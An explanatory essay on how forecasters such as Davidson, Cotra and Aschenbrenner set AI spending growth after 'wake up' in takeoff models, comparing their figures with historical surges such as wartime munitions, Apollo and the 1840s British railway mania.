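# Using past investment surges to estimate how fast AI spending grows once its promise is recognized

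## What has to be set, and how to measure it

Forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve depend partly on how much money people spend on it. Some economic models of AI development therefore project future spending, and in some of these, spending grows faster once governments, companies and investors recognize what advanced AI could be worth. How much faster is hard to say, because AI's own record of heavy spending is only a few years long. Forecasters therefore turn to earlier *spending surges*, periods of several years in which spending on one technology or project grows much faster than the economy: the railway booms of the nineteenth century, electrification, the telecom buildout of the 1990s, wartime production, the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

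The Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), makes the choice explicit. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks people do for pay and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. AI could readily automate a task if organizations would profit from rearranging their work so that AI could do it, and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority.

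### Why the model needs a spending path

Davidson assumes that what an AI system can do depends on the *effective compute* that went into training it. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Effective compute also gives credit for better algorithms: if a new training method gets the same result from half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles though the machines have done no more work. For the largest training run in the world at a given time,

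effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP.

Software is the quality of the algorithms, FLOP per dollar is the quality of the hardware for its price, and the last term is the budget. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars on FLOP).

(The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a continuously compounded growth rate is the slope of the logarithm.)

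Some of Davidson's figures show how much growth in spending affects the timeline. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In the period of fast spending, he has software growing at 31% a year, FLOP per dollar at 23% at first (doubling about every three years), and spending on FLOP at 22%. These rates sum to 76%, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes about twelve years. With the other rates unchanged, it would take a little over nine years if spending grew at 44%, and seventeen if spending stayed flat.

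That arithmetic is cruder than the model in two ways. It leaves out the work that AI does on AI research, which shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's simulations. It also treats the budget as one quantity, while Davidson splits it into the world's total spending on FLOP and the fraction of the world's FLOP that goes into the largest run. A developer can raise that fraction quickly by taking over existing chips, but only until it hits a cap. Railways and munitions plants are evidence about the growth of total spending, because they had to be newly built.

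Spending also affects the other two terms, after a delay. Research money improves chips and algorithms, and Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software he uses 1.25 doublings. Cumulative spending responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If growth in annual hardware research spending jumped from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years, so a surge in chip research that began with takeoff would have little time to improve chips.

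The growth of spending is not among the seven inputs that Davidson lists as having the most effect on the length of takeoff. The top two are the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap just described. Spending growth has a more visible effect on the date of full automation. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors", an earlier forecasting framework, let the cost of the largest training run grow at only 3% a year once it had reached about $200 billion. Davidson assumes faster growth in the share of world output going to a training run, which brings full automation forward by roughly two years, not counting any speed-up from AI's own labor.

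### Recognition as a switch

*Recognition*, which Davidson calls "wake up", is the moment when the important actors see AI's economic and strategic potential. In the model, each kind of research spending grows at about its recent rate until recognition, then switches to a higher rate that the user has set in advance. By default, recognition happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

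The threshold is easier to understand in dollars. In a companion post for general readers, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson equates 6% of cognitive tasks with about $3 trillion a year of economic value, and 20% with about $10 trillion. When he wrote, the world was spending roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. Investors who understood that a technology could plausibly yield trillions would presumably want to put in far more than that. The $3 trillion is what AI could add with a year's determined effort, so actual revenue might be much lower when the threshold is reached.

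A user sets the threshold, and the simulation produces a date of recognition that depends on how quickly compute and algorithms improve beforehand. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account of the model, therefore charts a distribution of recognition years beside the distribution of years for full automation.

At the switch, when AI's promise is recognized, annual growth in spending rises from about 4% to 17% for hardware research and from about 20% to 25% for software research. World spending on FLOP then grows at about 22% a year, doubling roughly every three years. Davidson chose these rates based on recent growth in the chip industry and a few historical expansions. The fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run also climbs steeply for a time.

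The switch simplifies how recognition would happen. Companies, ministries and pension funds will change their minds at different times, and some will have raised their budgets years before others are convinced. Davidson also doesn't model why anyone invests. He mentions two routes to more money, AI companies reinvesting what they earn and impressive demonstrations attracting outside investors, and then simply estimates an overall growth rate. He calls these "hacky assumptions". The timing and pace of the surge therefore both depend on inputs chosen by hand.

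Later modelers have tried to include more of the economics. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, imposes adjustment costs on expanding computing equipment and other capital, which helps explain why spending would rise over years instead of all at once. But users can still choose how large these costs are, and they need a basis for choosing sensibly. Evidence on how fast real industries have expanded is an obvious source.

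### Rate, duration and ceiling

Adding a surge to a model like Davidson's requires setting a *growth rate*, a *duration* and a *ceiling*. The growth rate is how fast spending grows after recognition. The duration is how long that growth rate lasts. The ceiling is the share of economic output at which spending stops outgrowing the economy. For a given starting level, the three are linked, because a faster growth rate reaches any ceiling sooner. A surge can also end well short of the ceiling if investors lose faith or the money runs out.

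In Davidson's model, spending surges until it reaches a cap, so the duration doesn't have to be set separately. He puts the cap at about 1% of world output for the largest training run and another 1% for hardware research, though his simulations usually reach full automation before training runs get that large. At the cap, spending still grows as fast as world output, so if AI raised world economic growth from 3% to 7%, capped spending would grow at 7% too.

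Spending may not grow at a constant rate. Davidson thinks annual spending on hardware research could plausibly more than double in one quick jump and then grow more slowly, which would improve chips sooner than his steady 17% growth does. But he doubts that the research sector could use that much money well all at once. Year-by-year records of past surges can help here, because they show whether spending jumped or rose gradually.

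### Instantaneous and annual growth

All of Davidson's rates are *instantaneous* growth rates, which is easy to miss and causes mistakes. Under an instantaneous rate g, spending compounds continuously and multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, where e is about 2.718. The *annual* growth rate, which is the increase from one year to the next, equals e^g − 1. Conversely, g is the natural logarithm of one plus the annual rate. The doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by g.

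| Instantaneous rate | Annual growth | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 19% | 4.1 years | 2.3 |
| 22% | 25% | 3.2 years | 3.0 |
| 36% | 43% | 1.9 years | 6.0 |
| 80% | 123% | 10 months | 55 |

The instantaneous and annual rates are nearly equal when growth is slow, but they differ greatly at the rates of a wartime program. A reader who mistook an instantaneous rate of 80% for an annual rate would expect spending to grow about 19-fold in five years, instead of 55-fold. Davidson's summary contains a small slip of this kind. It gives the growth in the fraction of chips devoted to the largest run as both about threefold a year and 72%, but an instantaneous rate of 72% only doubles the fraction each year, and tripling it takes a rate of 110%.

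Instantaneous rates are useful because they add in the equation above and average correctly over time. Suppose spending doubles one year and halves the next, ending where it began. The annual growth rates are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%. The instantaneous rates are +69% and −69%, which average to zero.

### Five measures for every precedent

Historians and statistical agencies report past surges in all sorts of ways, as miles of track, total project cost or percentage of a budget. Comparing them requires the same few numbers for each:

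- *Highest one-year growth*: the largest percentage rise in annual spending between two consecutive years of the surge.
- *Average growth from start to peak*: the constant rate that would carry spending from its level in the first year to its level in the highest year. As an instantaneous rate, it is the natural logarithm of peak spending over starting spending, divided by the number of years between.
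- *Ramp duration*: the number of years from the start of fast growth to the peak of annual spending.
- *Peak share of GDP*: spending in the highest year as a percentage of that year's national output (gross domestic product).
- *Fall after the peak*: the percentage by which annual spending drops in the years after its high point, with the number of years the drop took.

Average growth helps set the model's rate, ramp duration its duration, and peak share its ceiling. The highest single-year growth rate indicates how fast spending can grow when there are few constraints, so it is useful as an upper limit but a poor guide to sustained growth. Davidson's model does not include a fall after the peak, because it assumes that spending reaches its ceiling and then grows at the same rate as the economy. If past surges regularly collapsed after their peaks, that is a reason to doubt this assumption.

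Annual figures and project totals are easy to confuse. A project whose five-year cost equaled 1% of one year's output may never have taken even 0.5% in any single year. Inflation also distorts the figures, especially in wartime. Davidson intends his research rates to track real inputs, adjusted for quality, so a doubling of engineers' salaries should not count as growth if no more engineering gets done, but it does count when spending is measured in current dollars. Dividing by the same year's GDP removes general inflation, but not price rises specific to the inputs in high demand.

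Using a share of GDP also requires choosing whose GDP to measure against. Davidson's ceilings are shares of world GDP, while the records of past surges are mostly national. If a country produces a quarter of world GDP and spends 3% of its own GDP on railways, that is 0.75% of world GDP. Whether the limit on AI spending should be national or global depends on where the money comes from.

### The small-base effect

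Spending that starts from a small base can have a high growth rate even if the dollar increase is small. Two invented surges illustrate this, both in a country whose GDP stays at $1,000 billion. One is a new government program that starts from almost nothing, and the other is the expansion of an established industry. Their annual spending, in billions of dollars, is as follows.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
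|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Industry | 10 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 28 | 24 | 21 |

The five measures come out like this, with growth as annual rates.

| Measure | Program | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Highest one-year growth | 400% | 31% |
| Average growth from start to peak | 199% | 29% |
| Ramp duration | 4 years | 4 years |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.8% | 2.8% |
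| Fall after the peak | 50% in 2 years | 25% in 2 years |

The program is much the bigger surge when measured by growth, but the industry is more than three times as large when measured by share of GDP. Both rankings are correct. In its record year, the program grew 400% by adding $0.4 billion, while the industry added at least $3 billion in every year up to its peak.

The program's growth figures also depend heavily on the starting year. Counting from year 1, when spending had reached $0.5 billion, lowers average growth from 199% to 152%. Counting from year 2 lowers it to 100%, with a highest single year of 150%. The peak share of GDP is 0.8% whichever year is used. In the first year or two of a crash program, a state project that puts speed ahead of cost, spending may cover only some salaries and a rented building, so a growth figure is of little use unless the starting level is given beside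 it.

This matters most when a forecaster takes the growth rate from one precedent and applies it to spending that is already large. The program multiplied its budget by 80 in four years. If the industry had done the same from $10 billion, it would have spent $800 billion in year 4, four-fifths of the country's output.

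## How AI forecasters have used precedents

Davidson faced the small-base problem when he chose a growth rate for spending on FLOP. One of his precedents was munitions production in the Second World War, which grew at 20% to 45% in most of the countries he looked at and at up to 80% in the United States. He gave the 80% little weight because American production had started from a much smaller share of national output. Few forecasters have tried to take a growth rate from the past. Most have used past projects to set a ceiling on spending, or just to argue that an enormous sum is possible.

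### Davidson's 22%

When Davidson wrote, the semiconductor industry took in about $550 billion a year, and AI chips accounted for perhaps $20 billion of that. He expects that once AI's promise is recognized, with trillions of dollars of value in prospect, buyers will want more chips than anyone can make. Growth would then be limited by how quickly manufacturers can expand production and improve their designs. So Davidson asked how fast an industry can grow when demand is practically unlimited, and collected four indicators, all given as instantaneous rates.

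| Indicator | Growth found | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | mostly 20–45%, up to 80% in the US | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Davidson found the chip industry's revenue the least informative, because ordinary demand had limited its growth. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could outgrow the industry by taking customers and staff from rivals. That makes TSMC a better guide to growth when demand isn't the limit, though a whole industry can't grow this way. TSMC's spending on plant and equipment was growing at 35%, which suggested that higher prices weren't the main reason for its rising revenue. But its workforce was growing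 at just 8%, and Davidson doubted that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring.

Davidson lowered the growth estimate from munitions because chips have a much more complicated supply chain, and because much of the wartime growth came from refitting existing factories, which won't work for cutting-edge chips. The last row is calculated from the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. If the number of factories doubles in that time, the growth rate is 0.693 divided by the building time, or about 0.14 to 0.35 per year. The doubling assumes that each factory's experts help build one more while new staff train, which Davidson thinks is optimistic. But growth could also be faster, since companies with enough equipment and engineers could start several factories for each one they have.

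He then set the first row aside and averaged the midpoints of the other three ranges, (22.5 + 25 + 17.5) / 3, to get about 22%. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%. A figure above 40% would mean doubling chip production in under 21 months.

The munitions row, the only historical surge in the table, hardly affects the 22% average. Leaving it out gives 20%, and replacing its figure with 32.5%, the midpoint of the munitions growth Davidson found, gives 24%. Only the American maximum of 80% would make a big difference, raising the average to 40%, the top of his plausible range. His discounts matter about as much as his choice of indicators, because averaging the raw growth figures for the same three rows gives 26%. He calls his investment estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says that one significant figure would suit them better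 than two, which would round 22% to 20%.

The table doesn't include railways or telecoms. They are evidence about both how much money investors will put into a new technology and how fast builders can build, but Davidson assumes that money won't be the limit once AI's promise is recognized. A forecaster who thinks investors might hesitate or run out of funds has reason to add them.

Under the same assumption, Davidson's 22% measures growth in the number of chips in the world. He treats "dollars spent on FLOP" as that number and ignores any rise in the price of a chip of given quality. If chip output grew at 22% and prices at 10%, dollar spending would grow at 32%, and the extra ten points would buy no additional compute. Companies' reported capital expenditure includes price rises, so it can grow much faster than 22% without contradicting him.

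The indicators describe annual production, but a training run can also use chips made in earlier years. If production suddenly grows faster, the total stock of chips takes time to catch up. The Full Takeoff Model tracks production and the stock separately, which makes takeoff slightly slower.

### Research budgets and the largest training run

Davidson relies more on history for his 17% for hardware research. After the Second World War, US spending on defense research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962 (about 6-fold in total), civilian research 17% a year from 1950 to 1966 (15-fold), and space research 36% a year from 1954 to 1966 (75-fold). Davidson also gives a rate of 11% a year for all federal research from 1937 to 1953, but he considers that figure sketchy.

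Space research was able to grow 75-fold because it started small. When Davidson wrote, the semiconductor industry was already spending about $70 billion a year on research. A 75-fold increase would bring that to more than $5 trillion a year, over twice what the world then spent on all research.

Davidson's other evidence comes from ordinary times. Research effort in various fields has grown at 2% to 10% a year, and semiconductor research grew at about 10% in its early years before slowing. Research spending grew faster at some companies with booming sales. It grew at 19% a year from 2016 to 2021 at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and at 17% at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but at only 4% to 5% at TSMC. Davidson also noted that the number of papers about covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020. He took this as a sign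 that scientists can change fields quickly, though he doubted that the newcomers contributed as much as established experts.

This time he judged 17% reasonable without taking an average, and considered anything below 8% or above 35% surprising. He says this rate doubles research every three and a half years, but that would need 20%, and at 17% doubling takes four years.

For software research, Davidson had data only from AI itself. Between 2012 and 2020, the number of researchers publishing in three subfields, adjusted for salaries, grew at rates of 20% in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in machine learning on graphs. Davidson suspected that these rates were too high and put recent growth at 20%, rising to 25% once AI's promise is recognized. His rate for the surge is lower than the rates already measured in two of the three subfields. He admits that his figures are too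 conservative if the counts are right.

Davidson also used AI's own record to estimate how fast the fraction of the world's chips used in the largest training run would grow. The computation in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, a rate of 210%. Davidson subtracted 30 points for cheaper computation and 30 for higher total spending, which left 150% for the growing fraction. He expected engineering problems to slow this growth, and guessed that the fraction would grow tenfold every two years once AI's promise was recognized, a rate of about 110%. But the headline figure in his full report is 75%, close to the 72% in his summary. At either of those rates, a tenfold rise takes a little over three years. In the first years of the surge, spending on the largest run grows at 97% with the 75% figure, and would grow at 132% with the 110% figure. He thought the fraction could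 conceivably grow at rates from 55% to 450%.

Recent data give some support to the idea that the leading developers' share of chips can rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's data center capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and its internal forecasts imply growth of about 2.5 times a year to 2027. But a developer's total capacity is much larger than the capacity used for one training run, so these figures don't show which of Davidson's three rates is best.

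### Where the ceilings come from

Davidson bases his ceilings on the share of world output that goes to wages, about 60%, rather than on past surges. He reasons that once AI does the work of human brains, people might pay a comparable share to rent the chips it runs on. He lowers this to 10% because running AI has other costs and because AI might be cheaper than the workers it replaces. He also assumes that the largest training run uses at most a tenth of the world's computation in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months, which caps spending on that run at 1% of world output.

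His documents are inconsistent here too. The full report sets the ceiling on all computation at 10% of world output but then defends 30%, which looks like a leftover from a draft, and a footnote accordingly allows 3% for the largest run. The ceiling on hardware research is 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion, in the full report and 1% in the summary. Starting from $70 billion and growing at 17% a year, research spending would take about 21 years to reach the higher ceiling and 15 to reach the lower one, ignoring growth in the economy. The difference seldom matters because the median takeoff takes three years.

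*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, uses past megaprojects to help estimate the most that anyone would ever spend on computation for a single training run. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the economy and society.) By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. With these in mind, she put the maximum at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

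Whether that is cautious depends on the comparison. One percent of GDP is less than the total cost of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but more than their average yearly costs of about 0.3% and 0.9%. A training run usually lasts months, so the yearly figures are the closer match. Cotra also expected a whole AI project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, to cost two to ten times as much as the computation for the final run. If that still held at the ceiling, the project would cost 2% to 10% of GDP, more than the Manhattan Project and possibly far more than Apollo. But her ceiling of 1% of US GDP is only about 0.25% of world output, a quarter of Davidson's cap on the largest run.

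Cotra derived her growth rate from what large technology companies could afford to spend, not from the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Hadshar sets out the steps in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The biggest technology companies each held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and had market values around ten times as large, and she thought they might borrow 10% to 50% of that value for a project this promising. She expected the companies to grow too, so by 2040 one could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project, of which about $100 billion might buy computation for the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every 2.3 years, an instantaneous rate of 31%. Cotra rounds this to two years, but her model starts with a doubling time of 2.5 years,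 or 28%, which then lengthens as spending nears the ceiling.

This is a budget calculation that does not depend on the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Her result is fairly close to Davidson's 22%, although he considered factories rather than balance sheets.

### How the early forecasts have done

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median was $35 million for 2024, and their figures for 2050 implied that the cost would double only every 8.4 years, or grow 8% a year. When Hadshar put the group's median answers to this and other questions into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed more to that delay than any other input in the comparison.

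Forecasters who predicted low spending generally applied a modest multiplier to the current cost of training. Those who predicted high spending looked at company budgets and past megaprojects and assumed that spending would climb quickly toward those levels. The low approach failed almost immediately. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run so far had already passed the median forecast for 2024. Cotra's figure of $1 billion was more than ten times that estimate, and in 2022, after technology shares fell, she had said that a $1 billion run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

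Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* returned to the question in 2026, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. The post concluded that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close on willingness to spend", a verdict that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when they had improved by 200% a year.

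That is a good result for the spending forecasts but little evidence about the precedents behind them, because up to 2025 both forecasters relied on trends and on what companies could afford. Davidson's median for the largest training run of 2030 was about $4 billion, in line with Cotra's projection, and his 22% growth rate applies only after AI's promise is recognized. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of his report complained that nobody had validated the model and suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade. That test would be worthwhile, but it would mostly cover years before the spending surge. Testing the surge rate would require applying the same method to an earlier technology.

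### Proof that it can be done

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted much faster growth in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the world to "wake up" to AI soon and the US government to run its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. He put total AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Investment would roughly double every year, an instantaneous rate of 69%. He chose this rate because it was somewhat slower than the tripling he saw in the largest training clusters. He also cited a forecast by the chipmaker AMD that implied more than $700 billion of AI spending by 2027.

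Aschenbrenner cites precedents after making his forecast, to answer readers who find $1 trillion a year by 2027 absurd. He puts that sum at about 3% of US GDP. He reports the precedents in several units, so the table's last column converts them to a rough yearly share of GDP.

| Precedent | Aschenbrenner's figure | Rough yearly share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo | 0.4% of GDP in peak years | 0.4% |
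| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars | 0.6% of today's GDP |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | about 40% of a year's GDP in total | 4% |
| US borrowing in the Second World War | over 60% of GDP in total | 15%, over four years |
| All investment in China | over 40% of GDP every year | 40% |

The first two rows fall well short of 3%, though telecoms would be a larger share of the smaller 1990s economy. The last two are well above 3%, but one is a country fighting a world war and the other is everything a fast-growing country builds, from apartments to steel mills. Of the private investments in a single technology for which Aschenbrenner gives a share of GDP, only the British railways exceeded 3%. These precedents support his modest conclusion that $1 trillion a year would be dramatic but not unprecedented, but they don't support the rest of his path. Eight trillion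 dollars is more than a quarter of US GDP in 2024, and for sums that large Aschenbrenner himself turns to the total investment of countries in periods of very fast growth.

They also do not support his growth rate, because peaks and totals show how high spending went but not how long it took to get there. For example, railway investment equal to 4% of GDP a year for a decade could have doubled annually at the start or grown gradually throughout.

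In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) use two of the same precedents, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, to set a budget. They ask what the US government could train if it took over the country's AI computation and spent the same share of GDP as either project did at its peak. They put that share at 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year at today's GDP.

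Berg and Ho then estimate how much computation the larger sum would buy. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip they use as a standard, performs about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each dollar of its price, and they assume that later chips improve on this by 30% a year. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their full speed, and lower-precision arithmetic doubles their output. This comes to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second estimate, which extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and pools all the chips in the country, comes to about 3 × 10^29. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new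 gas-fired generation for 2027, so Berg and Ho don't expect power to stop the project.

Berg and Ho use the precedent to set a level of spending, and they assume the project reaches it immediately. They also assume that the political support and money are available, and don't predict that the government will do this. If the project spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, their first estimate would be half as large.

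Berg and Ho's second estimate is more relevant to setting a ceiling on spending. It requires about $230 billion of hardware a year, close to Apollo's share of GDP, and assumes that private purchases keep growing as they have been. Berg and Ho think a national project would bring progress forward by about a year just by putting everyone's chips under one organization. Private spending has since gone higher. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give the capital expenditure of the five largest US technology firms as $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 as roughly twice that. Although some of this money goes to things other than AI, a forecaster in 2026 can't treat 0.8% of US GDP as the upper limit for the whole industry.

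The forecasters also disagree about how much was spent on Apollo. Aschenbrenner puts its peak at 0.4% of GDP, Berg and Ho give 0.8%, and Cotra's total works out to 0.9% a year. Berg and Ho's figure covers all of NASA, which may account for part of the gap. But a spending ceiling based on Apollo could differ by a factor of two depending on which figure the modeler used.

### Forecasts from supply chains and company plans

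Forecasters writing in 2025 and 2026 had data on actual AI spending, and several of them dropped historical precedents. The AI Futures Project published a compute forecast with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on that work, the group expected the world's AI computing capacity to reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 assumes somewhat less because of supply-chain bottlenecks, above all in the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In its forecast, annual growth in AI compute falls from 3.4 times in the past to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. As instantaneous rates, these are 122%, 79% and 22%.

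Europe 2031's final growth rate of 22% matches Davidson's, although growth in compute and growth in the number of chips aren't quite the same. In Davidson's model, spending growth rises to 22% once AI's promise is recognized and then stays there, while Europe 2031 puts current growth far above 22% and forecasts that it will fall to that rate as manufacturers reach their limits.

AI can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking capacity from other products. Davidson knew that the AI chip market was growing at about 30% but gave this little weight, because he thought AI chips were displacing other chips without necessarily increasing total production. Aschenbrenner saw the same displacement as room to grow, and estimated that AI used 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024. Suppose AI used 7.5%, this advanced capacity grew at Davidson's 22%, and AI spending rose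 in proportion to the number of AI chips. Spending could then grow at Aschenbrenner's 69% for about five and a half years, until AI used all of TSMC's advanced capacity, and at only 22% afterward. The two rates are therefore compatible if the slower follows the faster, and a model with a single rate for the surge will get either the early years or the later ones wrong.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown for a related reason. Developers can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. Hundreds of thousands often need a new data center, which takes one to two years to build and costs several billion dollars. Davidson's figure for a chip factory is two to five years. Larger increases in spending therefore depend on things that take longer to build, so developers have to commit to the spending earlier.

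Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, taking the companies' investment as given and inferring what the companies must expect, since firms spending this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, the AI sector occasionally has a sudden boom in productivity, and the investment projected through 2027 makes sense if one boom multiplies that productivity by about 2.7. This method can be used to check whether a spending path is consistent with what investors could hope to earn, but it can't be used to forecast how fast spending will grow beyond 2027, because the path up to then is an input.

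The asset manager Vanguard still compares AI investment with four earlier investment cycles. Its chart aligns all five at their first year and shows the change in each one's share of GDP over the next eight years. Measuring the change in percentage points of GDP largely avoids the small-base effect. AI investment rises by about 1.1 points of GDP in its first three to four years, faster than most of the earlier cycles and faster than Vanguard had forecast in December 2025.

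## Railways in Britain and the United States

Annual spending on British railways jumped, which Aschenbrenner's ten-year total does not show. Spending more than doubled in 1845 and again in 1846, reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847, and then fell 70% in three years. American railroads went through similar cycles, with one boom ending around the crash of 1873 and another in the early 1880s.

### The British mania of the 1840s

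The best single source for Britain is Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a long study of the "Railway Mania" by a mathematician who works on technology bubbles. The table combines Odlyzko's investment and GDP series with the miles of new line that Parliament approved each year. (The mileages for 1848 and 1849 come from the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways.)

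| Year | Miles authorized | Spending (£ million) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% |
| 1849 | 16 | 24.8 | 4.2% |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% |

Over 1841–1850 the shares average 3.2% a year, a little below the 4% that Aschenbrenner's total implies. Nobody at the time could have drawn up this table, because modern scholars reconstructed the GDP figures and observers began tracking railway investment only during the mania.

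The average growth rate depends on the starting year. Spending grew at an instantaneous rate of 72% from 1844 to the peak, and 55% from 1843. The lower figure is safer because it is close to the rate from a second series. Odlyzko also lists the total capital invested in railways up to each year, and the yearly increases in that total grew at 52% from 1843 to 1847. Measured from 1844, the two rates are much further apart (72% against 47%), because the second series shows money being invested earlier. Inflation accounts for little of the growth. Wholesale prices rose 21% between 1843 and 1847, so adjusting for inflation lowers the 55% rate by about five percentage points.

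Railway spending already made up 1% of GDP in 1843 and still multiplied ninefold in four years, so the growth was not a small-base effect. By 1847 railways accounted for half of all investment in the country, up from a sixth in 1844. Other investment also rose, at least in money terms, from £25 million to £44 million.

### Why spending kept rising after share prices fell

A railway company needed legal power to make landowners sell, and only Parliament could grant it. Promoters had to submit their plans by November 30 for hearings in the following year's session, and Parliament usually approved projects late in that session. Construction typically began about a year after approval and took several more years.

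Investors paid for their shares on a similar schedule. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, describes a typical arrangement, in which the buyer of a £20 share put down a £1 deposit and the company "called" for the rest as work went on. Someone with £20 could therefore take twenty shares and double the money if each rose by £1, but would also be liable for up to £380 in future calls. Investors could easily subscribe to far more railway than the country's savers could comfortably pay for when the calls came.

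Share prices peaked well before spending did. Campbell's *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (2010) compiles a weekly index of the railways already running when the mania began. The index rose 72% between January 1843 and August 8, 1845, lost 18.5% by the end of November, held steady through 1846 and fell from January 1847. Railway companies spent £13.1 million in 1845 and £43.9 million in 1847, because the lines Parliament had approved in 1845 and 1846 were by then under construction.

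Spending also lagged at the start. In 1844 Parliament approved almost nine times as many miles of railway as the year before, but spending rose only 4%. British investors became enthusiastic about railways in 1843 and 1844 and spent heavily in 1845 and 1846. Davidson's switch to faster growth at recognition has no such delay. A modeler who takes the growth rate from this episode should allow a year or more between recognition and the surge.

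The same sequence had occurred a decade earlier on a smaller scale. Railway spending rose tenfold between 1834 and 1839, at an instantaneous rate of 46% a year, and peaked at 2% of GDP some years after the first boom in railway shares had collapsed. But those lines later paid their owners more than government bonds did. Odlyzko thinks this success misled the investors of the 1840s, who had seen shares collapse in railways that later proved profitable and so were slow to believe that the next boom had gone too far.

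### Authorized capital is not spending

Histories of the mania often describe it by what Parliament authorized rather than what companies spent, which makes it look much more dramatic. According to the Board of Trade, Parliament allowed companies to raise £132.6 million in the 1846 session, which was 23% of GDP and three times what they spent in their busiest year. The table measures the surge by both authorizations and spending, starting from 1843. Growth in authorizations is in miles because the Board's figures for money begin in 1846.

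| Measure | Authorized | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest one-year growth | 785% | 162% |
| Average growth from start to peak (instantaneous) | 130% | 55% |
| The same as annual growth | 268% | 74% |
| Ramp duration | 3 years | 4 years |
| Peak share of GDP | 23% | 7.3% |
| Fall after the peak | 70% in 1 year | 70% in 3 years |

Mistaking the left-hand column for spending would overstate the growth rate by a factor of more than two and the ceiling by a factor of three. It would also make the fall look like a sudden collapse.

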